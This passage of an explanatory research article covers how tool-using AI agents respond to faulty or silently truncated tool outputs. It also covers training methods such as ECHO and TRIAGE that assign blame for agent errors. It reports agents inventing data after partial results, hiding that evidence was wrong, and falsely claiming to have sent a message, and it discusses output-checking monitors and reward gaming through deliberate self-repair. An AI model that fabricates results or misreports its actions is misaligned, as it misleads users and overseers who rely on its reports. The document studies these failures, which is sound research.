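A second experiment gives better evidence because only the tool's output varied, while the task, the tool and the moment of the fault stayed the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs after misleading partial data, about 20 percent after an empty result and 16.0 percent after an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and none with a denial. The smallest Llama model fabricated in 37 percent of runs with partial data and 33 percent with a denial, so it seems to fabricate even without misleading data.

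Telling agents to report missing data and never invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall, but with partial data the rate went from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that has not noticed the missing rows will not know that the instruction applies.

### Checking answers in code

The researchers then added a monitor that compares the agent's answer with what its tools returned. Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. For totals, averages and counts, it also repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved. A stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives advice after visible errors and checks whether the final answer addresses the right question. After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once.

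With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. When code alone checked the final answers, fabrication was 13.4 percent and correct answers were 54.7 percent. An earlier version that asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The code checks didn't help with partial data, where fabrication was 40.7 percent with them and 38.3 percent without. The full monitor reduced it only to 32.1 percent. In the revenue task, adding up the 400 retrieved rows again would give the same $1.1 million. That would confirm the agent's arithmetic but not reveal that the other 400 rows are missing, which a row count could do.

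Agents handle faulty tools better when they receive a signal of the fault. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector added a warning to suspicious tool results, and the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models. The agents' prompt already included a general instruction to inspect unexpected outputs, which was evidently not enough. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that the rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled the failure.

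### Which faults do the most damage?

Kraishan measured how often models noticed a fault separately from how often they recovered from it. The six models he tested treated a loud fault as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials and a silent one in 58.8 percent. They reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had succeeded. An instruction to check every result made no difference for the two models he tried it on.

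That baseline matters for anyone who wants agents to be more suspicious of their tools. Suppose one result in 100 is silently wrong, and all reports about successful calls are false alarms. At these rates, only about 2 percent of the problems the agent reported would be real.

Silent faults also did the most harm in *PlanBench-XL*, a benchmark of shopping tasks by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026). The researchers replaced tools that the agent needed with ones that returned an error, returned a useless value (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund) or did a related but different job. All four models in this comparison were least accurate with the useless values. Agents also tried to reuse values from unreliable tools in 12.0 percent of calls in that condition, slightly more than the 9.7 percent when the replacement tools returned errors.

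Results from two other benchmarks suggest the opposite. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with five kinds of tool fault. Outright execution failures reduced task scores most, to an average of 0.31, while incomplete results reduced them less. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports success rates of 98.75 percent with timeouts, 97.5 percent with partial responses and 93.75 percent with rate limits, which are refusals to serve an agent that sends too many requests. Its ranking is weak evidence because these rates reflect only one, two and five failures in 80 episodes each, and the models tested (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are old.

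Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the benchmarks measure. Wang and colleagues and Gupta both measured whether the agent completed the task. By that measure, loud faults look worse in the Carnegie Mellon study too, since agents got the right answer in 6.6 percent of runs with denied permission, compared with 39.5 percent with partial data. A permanent loud fault often stops the agent from finishing, and the agent usually admits that it didn't finish. With a silent fault, agents reach the right answer more often, but they also state a wrong answer as fact more often.

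Agents can still be dishonest when a tool's failure is obvious. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't download a file because the tool was unavailable, so it made up the file's contents.

### Trusting a tool over a correct answer

Believing a wrong tool result is more clearly a mistake when the agent could have answered correctly without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of three tools and measured how often the false content appeared in the final answers of 14 models. They also calculated this rate for only the items each model had answered correctly without the tool.

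| Tool | All items | Items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent that summarizes documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The figures for web search call for some caution. The false values had once been true or were easy to confuse with the right ones, and the search results were rewritten to fit them. An agent whose memory might be out of date has some reason to believe such results. It has less reason to believe corrupted arithmetic results. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the arithmetic problems unaided, but accepted corrupted results on 49 to 60 percent of those they could solve.

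Agents also seem to give more weight to results from their own tool calls. Six models adopted 40.2 percent of the corrupted calculations when a tool returned them, compared with 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools, so the source of the calculations may not explain the whole gap.

Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the runs in which they adopted a false calculation, and mentioned the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Yet across search and arithmetic, the 14 models warned the user in only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained false content. Some agents detect the problem but don't act on it, so silent ingestion can't be the whole explanation.

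The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. In the Carnegie Mellon study, removing written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3 to 25.6 percent without changing the share of correct answers. Yang and colleagues also found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted less false content. But the reasoning models Kraishan tested treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Part of this difference may arise because he counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it.

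People make similar mistakes with automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kraishan compares his silent faults to cases in which operators accept a wrong output because nothing in how it is presented shows that it is wrong, but he cautions that the mechanism may be different. Researchers who study people also distinguish failing to notice a malfunction from failing to respond to it, and the agents in these studies make both mistakes.

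### Right answers that conceal a bad result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked at how agents recover from false evidence. The researchers started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In each of 3,175 trials, they replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. The trials covered three models and six kinds of alteration.

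Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5 percent of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8 percent, they got it right without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually not when it was false and fluently written.

An agent that recovers silently may not have believed the faulty tool. It may have preferred a later search result without saying so, or known the answer all along. But the user never learns that one of the sources was wrong, and the agent might have repeated the false claim if later searches had not corrected it.

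A reward based on the final answer can't distinguish these cases. Suppose that, roughly as in the study, four of eight attempts recover silently, three recover and report the bad evidence, and one gets the answer wrong. Under GRPO, all seven correct attempts get an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so training reinforces silent recovery as strongly as recovery that reports the bad evidence. The same reward slightly favors guessing over admitting failure, because an invented answer will occasionally be right.

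Wang and colleagues propose a stricter measure, under which an attempt succeeds only if the final answer is right and every step is valid. This would exclude an attempt that relied on a false result and got the right answer by luck. However, someone has to judge each step, and an attempt could still pass if the agent properly ignored the bad result without saying so.

### What the tests show about training

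None of these results shows how the models' trainers treated tool failures. An agent might accept truncated data because its trainers excused tool errors, because its tools almost never failed during training, or because it learned from text in which database results are usually right. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models handle noise badly because their training data was clean, but they didn't test this by training a model on noisier data.

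Testing the effect of a training rule requires training copies of the same model under different rules. Penalizing wrong answers may not be enough by itself to stop agents from believing false tool results. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to reward correct answers on a mixture of true and false search results, and this changed the adoption of false results by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The tests also can't show that agents check too rarely in ordinary use, because the researchers injected faults into most or all of the runs they analyzed. A real database may truncate only one result in a thousand. At that rate, the row count in the revenue example wouldn't be worth running, and trusting the database would be sensible. Showing that agents check too little would take a test with realistic fault rates and a penalty for each check.

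Models stronger than the four in the Carnegie Mellon study already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any models it had released, but neither appears in these fault studies. One case in *AgentAbstain* (2026) shows some signs of progress. When a tool was unavailable, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined to substitute an unsuitable one, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash made the substitution without saying so.

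However, capability alone has not solved the problem. Yang and colleagues also gave corrupted search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false value about half the time, and did so on 33 to 40 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

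## Can an agent be penalized only for what it could have known?

An agent that ignores a warning about missing rows and one that got no warning can both report the same wrong total and get a reward of 0. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method called ECHO that tries to tell such cases apart. A separate language model, the judge, looks for decisions that were wrong given what the agent knew when it made them. Training then adjusts the credit for those decisions, on top of the usual final reward.

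### Four kinds of decision

Diao and colleagues explain the method with a shopping task. A user wants item A and insists on paying only by gift card. The agent takes five steps:

1. It selects item B, which has the identifier K72.
2. It checks whether K72 is in stock.
3. It continues to use K72 after a mismatch with the user's request has become visible.
4. It switches to item A.
5. It pays by credit card.

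Step 1 is a new error, because the agent could see that the user wanted item A. Step 2 is an inherited consequence. Nothing yet showed that K72 was the wrong item, so checking the stock was reasonable. Step 3 is a missed correction, since the agent could now see the problem and had a way to fix it. Step 4 is a successful correction, which counts only if a tool result confirms the repair. Step 5 is another new error, unrelated to the first.

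The judge must name a specific alternative to label something a missed correction. This can be a permitted call whose arguments the agent already knew, asking the user, or stopping. If the agent could see a problem but could do nothing about it, the judge gives no label and ECHO adds no penalty. In one real example, a banking tool returned an error because its withdrawal function was undefined, and an untrained model repeated the call unchanged. Diao and colleagues classify this as a missed correction because the model could have reported the failure instead.

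### Why the judge must not see the ending

The judge first reads the whole episode and lists possible errors. It needs the later steps because an error often becomes apparent long after the decision that caused it. For example, K72 looks like any other identifier until step 3. The later steps also show whether an error spread and whether a repair worked.

However, a judge that reads the whole episode can blame the agent for missing something the agent had no way to see. Suppose the revenue agent adds up 400 rows, and a later count returns 800. The count shows that the first result was incomplete, so the judge may conclude that the agent was careless to trust that result.

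ECHO therefore assesses each selected action again in a separate request. This request contains only the history visible to the agent, the action and the tool descriptions, not the suspicions from the first reading. If an earlier warning had dropped out of the agent's context window, the request omits it too. With fixed settings, the verdict on an action can't depend on what happened afterwards. Courts similarly judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done at the time.

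The judge reassesses at most eight actions per episode. Up to six come from its list of suspected errors, in the order they occurred, and two are other actions it might have overlooked. Eight actions easily cover the shopping task but would leave most of a 100-turn episode unexamined.

### Splitting the blame for one consequence

Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the wrong item. Penalizing each step for the whole problem would count it twice. ECHO instead calculates the size of the consequence and divides it equally among the responsible steps.

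It starts by giving the task's requirements weights that add up to 1. There are two requirements here, the right item and the right payment method, so each gets 0.5. It multiplies this weight by a severity of 0 for unconfirmed harm, 0.5 for reversible harm and 1 for final harm. The agent was able to switch to item A, so the wrong item counts as reversible:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in total, or 0.125 each for steps 1 and 3.

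The full penalty also has a fixed part, so that a bad decision counts for something even if its effects are small. With the published settings, each error gets a weight of

0.25 + 0.75 × its share of the consequence.

Steps 1 and 3 therefore get 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.34 each. If the credit card payment is final, step 5 alone is responsible for a consequence of 0.5 and gets 0.63. ECHO scales these weights so that the penalties in one episode never add up to more than 0.5. The result is about 0.13 for each of steps 1 and 3, and 0.24 for step 5. (This leaves out a further adjustment, which raises the weight of errors that affect more requirements.)

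Dividing blame equally is a convention. Diao and colleagues point out that a single failed episode isn't enough to determine how much each error mattered. When there are two errors, either one might have been enough to cause the failure, or it might have taken both. Formal definitions of responsibility, such as Chockler and Halpern's, treat these cases differently, but the log looks the same in both.

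Oddly, under this convention, an additional mistake can reduce the penalties for other mistakes. If the agent ignores the mismatch twice instead of once, three steps share the consequence, and the penalty for step 1 falls from 0.13 to 0.10, although step 1 is just as bad. The limit on total penalties also lowers the penalty for the unrelated payment error from 0.24 to 0.20.

### Limiting the reward for fixing one's own mistake

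An agent rewarded for repairs may learn to make mistakes so that it can fix them. By the same arithmetic, step 4 would earn about 0.22 for restoring the right item. Step 1 lost only 0.13, so the two steps together would gain 0.09.

ECHO therefore limits the agent's credit for repairing its own error to half the penalty for making it. Step 4 gets 0.07, so the error and its repair together lose 0.07. If the shop's own system had introduced the wrong item, the same repair would earn the full 0.22, because the agent didn't create the problem. The agent can earn this credit only once for each outside fault.

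The table shows the results, with the ordinary GRPO penalty in the last column. That penalty is −0.20 per step, assuming that the episode has an advantage of −1 and that all five steps are equally long.

| Step | Type | ECHO's adjustment | Total with the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selects the wrong item | New error | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 2. Checks its stock | Inherited consequence | 0 | −0.20 |
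| 3. Continues despite the mismatch | Missed correction | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 4. Switches to the right item | Successful correction | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| 5. Pays by credit card | New error | −0.24 | −0.44 |

The limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will make fewer mistakes. Diao and colleagues give a counterexample in which one parameter affects both the chance of making an error and the chance of repairing it. If the parameter affects the repair more than four times as strongly as the error, training can make the error more likely, even though making the error and then repairing it always loses credit overall.

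### What happens when a tool fails

For faults outside the agent's control, ECHO assesses only how the agent responds. Suppose the revenue query times out and the server's records confirm an outage. The judge doesn't penalize the agent for the timeout. If the agent retries and gets all 800 rows, the retry can earn full credit as a repair. If a sensible retry fails because of another outage, the agent gets neither credit nor a penalty from the judge. If the agent makes up a total, that is a new error.

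The rule rewards a repair only when records show where the fault came from. A trainer who has no log of silent faults therefore can't use ECHO to reward an agent for recovering from them.

ECHO's standard is also lenient about silent faults. It treats a discrepancy as visible only if the agent has seen evidence of it, which excludes missing information that the agent had no reason to expect. An agent that receives 400 tidy rows and never asks for a row count would probably get no penalty from the judge, even where the benefit of the count is twice the burden of getting it. A tool description that warned of incomplete results might change the verdict, because the judge can read it too.

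The agent's remaining reason to count the rows comes from the final reward, which ECHO keeps. That reward also undermines the attempt to penalize only avoidable mistakes. In the table, the stock check still gets −0.20 although it was not at fault, and the successful repair gets −0.13. As in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, a retry that works still shares the penalty for a failed episode, which ECHO reduces but does not necessarily remove.

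When every attempt in a group fails, the final reward provides no training signal, but the agent can still learn from ECHO's adjustments. In those groups, ECHO penalizes the agent only for decisions that the judge considers avoidable.

### How well ECHO works

Diao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 92 customer-service tasks from the training portion of τ²-Bench. They compared the trained models with other Qwen3-sized agents on six benchmarks. BFCL tests function calls, τ-bench and τ²-Bench simulate customer service, ToolSandbox has tools that depend on one another's state, and ACEBench-Agent tests longer tasks in English and Chinese.

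| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B | Best rival | ECHO | Qwen3 8B | Best rival | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3, multi-turn | 25.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| BFCL-v4 | 38.6 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| τ-bench | 33.4 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 36.7 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 | 33.1 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 59.7 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 55.3 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

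ECHO came first on five of the six benchmarks at both sizes, though some leads are small enough to be due to chance. The competing methods also used different training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of assigning credit differently.

On τ²-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.51 points higher when trained with ECHO than when trained on the final reward alone, and 2.77 points higher than when penalized only for its first error. Penalizing only the first error therefore achieved about 70 percent of ECHO's improvement over the final reward. On BFCL-v3, the best simple rule, penalizing every error the judge identified, achieved about half of ECHO's 8.76-point improvement. Much of the benefit seems to come from penalizing specific mistakes at all, and the rest from choosing more carefully which ones to penalize.

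Diao and colleagues also removed ECHO's components one at a time. Performance fell most when they removed the separate assessment based on the visible history, and least when they removed the limit on self-repair credit. The first result supports hiding the ending from the judge. But removing that assessment also removes a second check of each suspected error, so hindsight may not explain the whole drop.

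None of these experiments tests the rule for tool faults directly. The appendices describe no runs with deliberately broken tools, and the benchmarks' own tools rarely broke. The logs of 14,014 attempts by the untrained models contain only 51 explicit runtime errors.

The benchmarks do include obstacles that the agent can see and remove. In one case, a message failed to send because cellular service was off. Both the untrained and the trained model turned service on, but only the trained model resent the message. The untrained model claimed to have delivered it. This is encouraging for failures that produce an error message, but an agent that learns to respond to those hasn't necessarily learned to question a plausible result.

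### Would a judge with hindsight be better?

Several training methods are designed to give the judge information that the agent lacked when it acted. CriticSearch, which Zhang describes in his survey, gives its judge the whole episode and the correct answer. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the actual outcome into a model's prompt, then uses the model to estimate which actions led to that outcome.

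*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). A judge scored how much each action had helped, and they added the judge's scores to the GRPO advantage.

| Training signal | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
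| With a judge that sees only the history | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| With a judge that sees the whole episode | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In one episode, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, then took it out and heated it. Seeing only the history, the judge scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. After seeing the whole episode, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. The judge was bad at planning, and it could use the later steps to work out what the earlier ones were for.

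This is a serious problem for judging decisions from the visible history, because a judge that plans badly may mistake a good decision for a bad one. ECHO's judge looks for violations of stated requirements instead of rating the agent's whole plan, which reduces the danger but can't remove it.

Whether an action helped is still a different question from whether the agent should have acted differently. Liu and colleagues did not add random tool faults. With such a fault, such as a database dropping half the rows, a correct query may not have helped, and a judge with hindsight could give it a low score. The ending helps show what an action did, which is also how ECHO uses it, but it can mislead a judge about what the agent should have expected.

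The wording of the judge's question also matters. Liu and colleagues showed a judge the whole episode and asked, for each action, whether the task would succeed after it. The household agent then scored 69.3 percent, lower than with the final reward alone. Every action in an episode leads to the same ending, so the judge gave useful and useless actions similar scores.

### Judging what each step achieved

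*TRIAGE* (2026) describes a simpler method that doesn't ask what the agent could have known. Its judge sorts actions into four roles with fixed values:

| Role | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Choosing the required size | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Opening a cabinet for the first time | +0.5 |
| No progress | Clicking "buy" again after the purchase | −0.1 |
| Regression | Buying the wrong product | −0.5 |

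Pointless repetition also counts as regression. Training multiplies the value by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the task, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The judge's input covers up to five steps each before and after the action but excludes the final reward, so the judge has limited hindsight.

The roles help with two cases that GRPO handles badly. In one failed shopping task, the agent was looking for a desk but clicked on a Christmas kitchen mat. It then sensibly searched twice more, but chose the mat again and bought it. GRPO penalizes the new searches as much as the purchase, while TRIAGE gives them some credit. In a successful household task, the agent examined the same fridge 15 times in a row. GRPO rewards all 15 examinations, and TRIAGE rewards them less.

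With a 7-billion-parameter agent, TRIAGE raised success from 79.6 to 87.5 percent on household tasks, from 43.3 to 48.1 on search questions and from 70.1 to 77.2 on shopping. Replacing the roles with a single progress score from the same judge gave 84.8, 45.9 and 72.1 percent, so the roles seem to help beyond providing extra feedback.

But the adjustments are small. If a successful household attempt has an advantage of +1, a regressive action gets +0.9 and a decisive one gets +1.2, before TRIAGE rescales the batch. The roles also don't account for broken tools. A correct query that times out would probably count as no progress, and the judge could misclassify an unsuccessful retry as pointless repetition.

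### When the judge is wrong

A poor judge can make training worse than having no judge. The TRIAGE experiments used an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering. Turning off that reasoning lowered the agent's success to 76.8 percent on household tasks and 65.4 percent on shopping, both below plain GRPO. Without reasoning, the judge was particularly bad at spotting regression in successful attempts. Its F1 score for this, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 29 out of 100, compared with 86 with reasoning. Two human annotators agreed on 88 percent of 135 actions, which suggests that the roles are somewhat ambiguous even to people.

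ECHO tries to filter out unreliable judgments before they affect training. It sorts the judgments into six groups by type of event and by whether the evidence is explicit or requires interpretation. Human annotators check a sample from each group, and training uses a group only if its sample has at least 50 cases and a cautious statistical upper limit on the error rate is no more than 10 percent. This test is quite strict, since a sample of 50 cases can contain no mistakes and a sample of 100 can contain at most three.

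That test measures errors on a fixed sample, but the agent changes as it learns. A judge that is accurate on the early agent's obvious mistakes may be less accurate on the later agent's subtle ones. Diao and colleagues therefore recommend checking newly labeled episodes during training.

The model that is best at using tools isn't necessarily the best judge. When Diao and colleagues trained the same agent with five different judges, the version judged by Kimi-K2.6 Thinking scored highest on τ²-Bench, 1.24 points above the version judged by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, although the Qwen model itself scored higher than Kimi on BFCL-v4. Trainers would do better to test candidate judges on labeled episodes than to choose the model that is best at the tasks.

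Verdicts on the same episode can also change from one run to the next. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reran two judging prompts after about two months. The judge that checked every step repeated its earlier decision on 392 of 400 episodes, while the one that saw only the agent's final reply did so on 289. This favors step-by-step judging, although a judge can also repeat a wrong decision.

### Using rules instead of a judge

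*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures using fixed rules and evidence from running the agent's calls, without relying on a judge's opinion. For example, the rules check whether the agent made a call when one was necessary, and whether its calls left the system in the right state. An AI assistant reviewed 60 of the diagnoses and agreed with 57.

During training, SEAL uses the diagnoses to give the agent hints about its common mistakes, which it removes for testing. It also uses them to choose a weight between 0.5 and 2 that multiplies each episode's GRPO advantage. Failures with clear evidence and an obvious remedy generally get larger weights. The final reward stays the same, and a failed episode never gets a positive advantage.

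On the multi-turn BFCL-v3 tasks, SEAL raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's score to 40.25 percent, compared with 30.75 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. There is little evidence that the weights help on their own. Starting from a version with fixed hints and uniform weights, switching to diagnostic weights raised the score by 0.75 points, or three tasks out of 400. Adapting the hints to the agent's recent failures instead lowered it by 0.25 points. Doing both raised it by 5.5 points, but Hu and colleagues ran each version only once.

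The weights also apply to whole episodes, so they can't separate good decisions from bad ones. Suppose an agent correctly refrains from calling a tool on two turns, then leaves the system in the wrong state on a third. SEAL's initial weights for these turns are 1.8, 1.8 and 1.0, which average 1.53. If the episode fails, training penalizes all three turns about 50 percent more than usual, and the increase comes entirely from the two turns the agent got right.

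Rules like these can identify a wrong result more reliably than a judge can, but they can't establish whether the agent had any reason to suspect an error. SEAL ignores errors in the grader when it calculates the weights. It also has no label for a broken tool, so if a tool's silent fault leads to a wrong result, the agent gets the same kind of diagnosis as if it had made the mistake itself.

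## Can rerunning an episode show who was at fault?

A trainer who can rerun a failed episode can test what would have happened if the agent or the tool had behaved differently, which a judge reading the log can only estimate. In the revenue task, she replaces the 400 rows with the full 800 and lets the agent continue. If the agent now reports $2.4 million, the failure depended on the tool. She then tests the agent by keeping the 400 rows, replacing one of its actions with a better one, such as counting the rows before adding them up, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

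Lawyers call this the but-for test, because a cause is something but for which the harm would not have happened. The two reruns can come out in four ways:

| Does a correct tool output prevent the failure? | Does a better action prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The tool drops rows, and no available check would reveal it |
| No | Yes | The tool works, but the agent adds up the wrong column |
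| Yes | Yes | The tool drops rows, and the agent skips a count that would have exposed the fault |
| No | No | The agent asks for the wrong year, and the tool also drops rows |

When the trainer reruns the episode, she keeps the agent's parameters and everything it did before the fault, including its query, and lets it write the rest again. If she also kept its report of $1.1 million, supplying all 800 rows would change nothing, and the tool would seem blameless.

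### What one action adds to the reward

Researchers made comparisons of this kind long before language models used tools. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied how to reward many separate programs that work toward one goal. Suppose ten agents each add up one region's orders, the team earns a point for each correct region, and nine agents are right. If every agent receives the team's reward, all ten get 9, including the one that made a mistake. A difference reward subtracts what the team would have earned if agent i had taken some default action instead:

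Dᵢ = R(all actions) − R(all actions, with agent i's action replaced by the default).

If the default is to report nothing, the nine correct agents get 1 each and the other gets 0. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's reward. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls one version the "wonderful life utility" because it roughly measures how much worse things would have been if the agent had never existed.

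Difference rewards have two practical problems, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, tried to solve. The trainer usually needs a simulator to find out what the default action would have earned, and it is often unclear what the default should be. Their method, COMA, trains a network Q to predict the reward from the situation s and the actions u of all the agents. It then compares agent i's action with the average over everything that agent might have done:

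Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ | hᵢ) × Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by u′).

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions u′, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, but the formula also works if the other agent is a query tool.

Say the revenue agent counts the rows a quarter of the time. When the tool has dropped rows, counting leads to the right total in 80 percent of cases and skipping the count never does, so the average success rate is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Each choice is scored by its own success rate minus that average, which gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for skipping the count and 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 for counting. When the tool works, both choices succeed and both score zero (leaving out the small penalty for checking). As in Mao and colleagues' method, the agent isn't penalized for the fault itself.

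If faults occur in 5 percent of calls, these figures average −0.01 for skipping and +0.03 for counting, which are the ordinary advantages of the two choices. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives the general result that when the alternative action comes from the agent's own policy, the expected difference in reward equals the advantage. A trainer who reruns episodes in this way is therefore assigning blame with the same quantity that policy gradient methods already use, but measuring it with less noise from random tool faults.

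### When the agent and the tool both fail

Suppose the agent asks for the wrong year and the tool drops half the rows. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong total, so neither the agent nor the tool is at fault under the but-for test. The agent's difference reward is 0 − 0 = 0, even though its query was wrong.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by considering every order in which someone could make the corrections. Let N be the set of n participants and v(S) the reward after correcting those in the group S. Participant i's share of the lost reward is

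φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. With two participants, this is the average of what correcting i gains when it comes first and when it comes second. Here correcting the agent first gains 0 and correcting it second gains 1, so its share is ½. The tool's share is also ½, and Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss.

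Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, reach the same figure differently. They find the smallest number k of other changes that would make the outcome depend on an action, and define the action's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1). In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1. The wrong query and the faulty tool each have responsibility ½, because the outcome would depend on either one if the other were fixed.

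The calculation also depends on how much detail the trainer records. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only who threw gives each child responsibility ½, but one that also records whose rock hit the bottle can give Suzy 1 and Billy 0. Similarly, if the agent misspells the table's name, the query fails before the faulty tool can drop any rows, so the tool's fault does no harm in that episode.

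Clearing both parties is less serious in training than in court, where there is usually only one accident to judge. An agent that tends to ask for the wrong year will also do so in the 95 percent of episodes where the tool works, and in those episodes the query alone causes the low reward.

### When a check would have caught the fault

Now suppose the query is right, the tool drops half the rows, and the agent skips the row count. Assume for simplicity that counting would certainly have led to the right total. Correcting either mistake would then fix the total, so both are causes under the but-for test. Whichever correction comes first gains 1 and the other gains nothing, so each mistake's Shapley share is again ½. But each mistake's degree of responsibility is now 1, because correcting it alone changes the outcome. Degrees of responsibility, unlike Shapley shares, can add up to more than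 1.

Responsibility takes the facts as known, including facts that the agent couldn't see. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which is the expected responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before it acted:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (responsibility in that situation).

If the agent reasonably put the probability of dropped rows at 5 percent, its blame for skipping the count is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. In the other 95 percent of situations, the total is right, so there is no failure to be responsible for.

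This measure gives a very different result for the wrong-year query. If the user had clearly stated the year, the agent should have known that its query would produce a wrong total. Its responsibility would be 1 if the tool worked and ½ if it didn't, so its blame is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × ½ = 0.975.

| | Wrong year and dropped rows | Dropped rows and skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Causes under the but-for test | Neither | Both |
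| Shapley share of each | ½ | ½ |
| Responsibility of each | ½ | 1 |
| Agent's blame | 0.975 | 0.05 |

The Shapley value is the same in both cases, and responsibility is higher for the skipped check than for the wrong query. Only blame reflects that the agent could easily have known about one problem but probably not about the other.

The result depends on whose beliefs the trainer uses. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, his blame is 0 under his own beliefs but high under the beliefs he should have had, since the danger was well documented. Similarly, an agent that never considers missing rows would get no blame if the trainer used the agent's own beliefs, which would favor agents that know little about their tools. If the trainer used the beliefs the agent should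 have had, and the tool's description warned that half of all large results arrive incomplete, the agent's blame would be 0.5. Using beliefs formed after the failure would raise it to nearly 1. ECHO's judge avoids this hindsight by not seeing the ending.

To decide whether the agent should have checked, the trainer has to compare the 0.02 penalty for checking with the expected loss that the check would have prevented, which is the blame of 0.05 multiplied by the loss of 1. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave this comparison out of their definition of blame, so an agent would get the same blame for skipping a check that takes an hour as for skipping one that takes a second.

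### Agents that react to what they see

Responsibility gets more complicated when later decisions depend on earlier ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied sequences of decisions by several agents, each of which sees only part of the situation. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way. An influential definition of causation still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because, with the poisoned wine held fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim.

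Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered episode as in the real one. Under this rule, a trainer can't rerun the episode with 800 rows but keep the report the agent wrote after seeing 400. In simulations of a card game, correcting for this mismatch in information and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the method.

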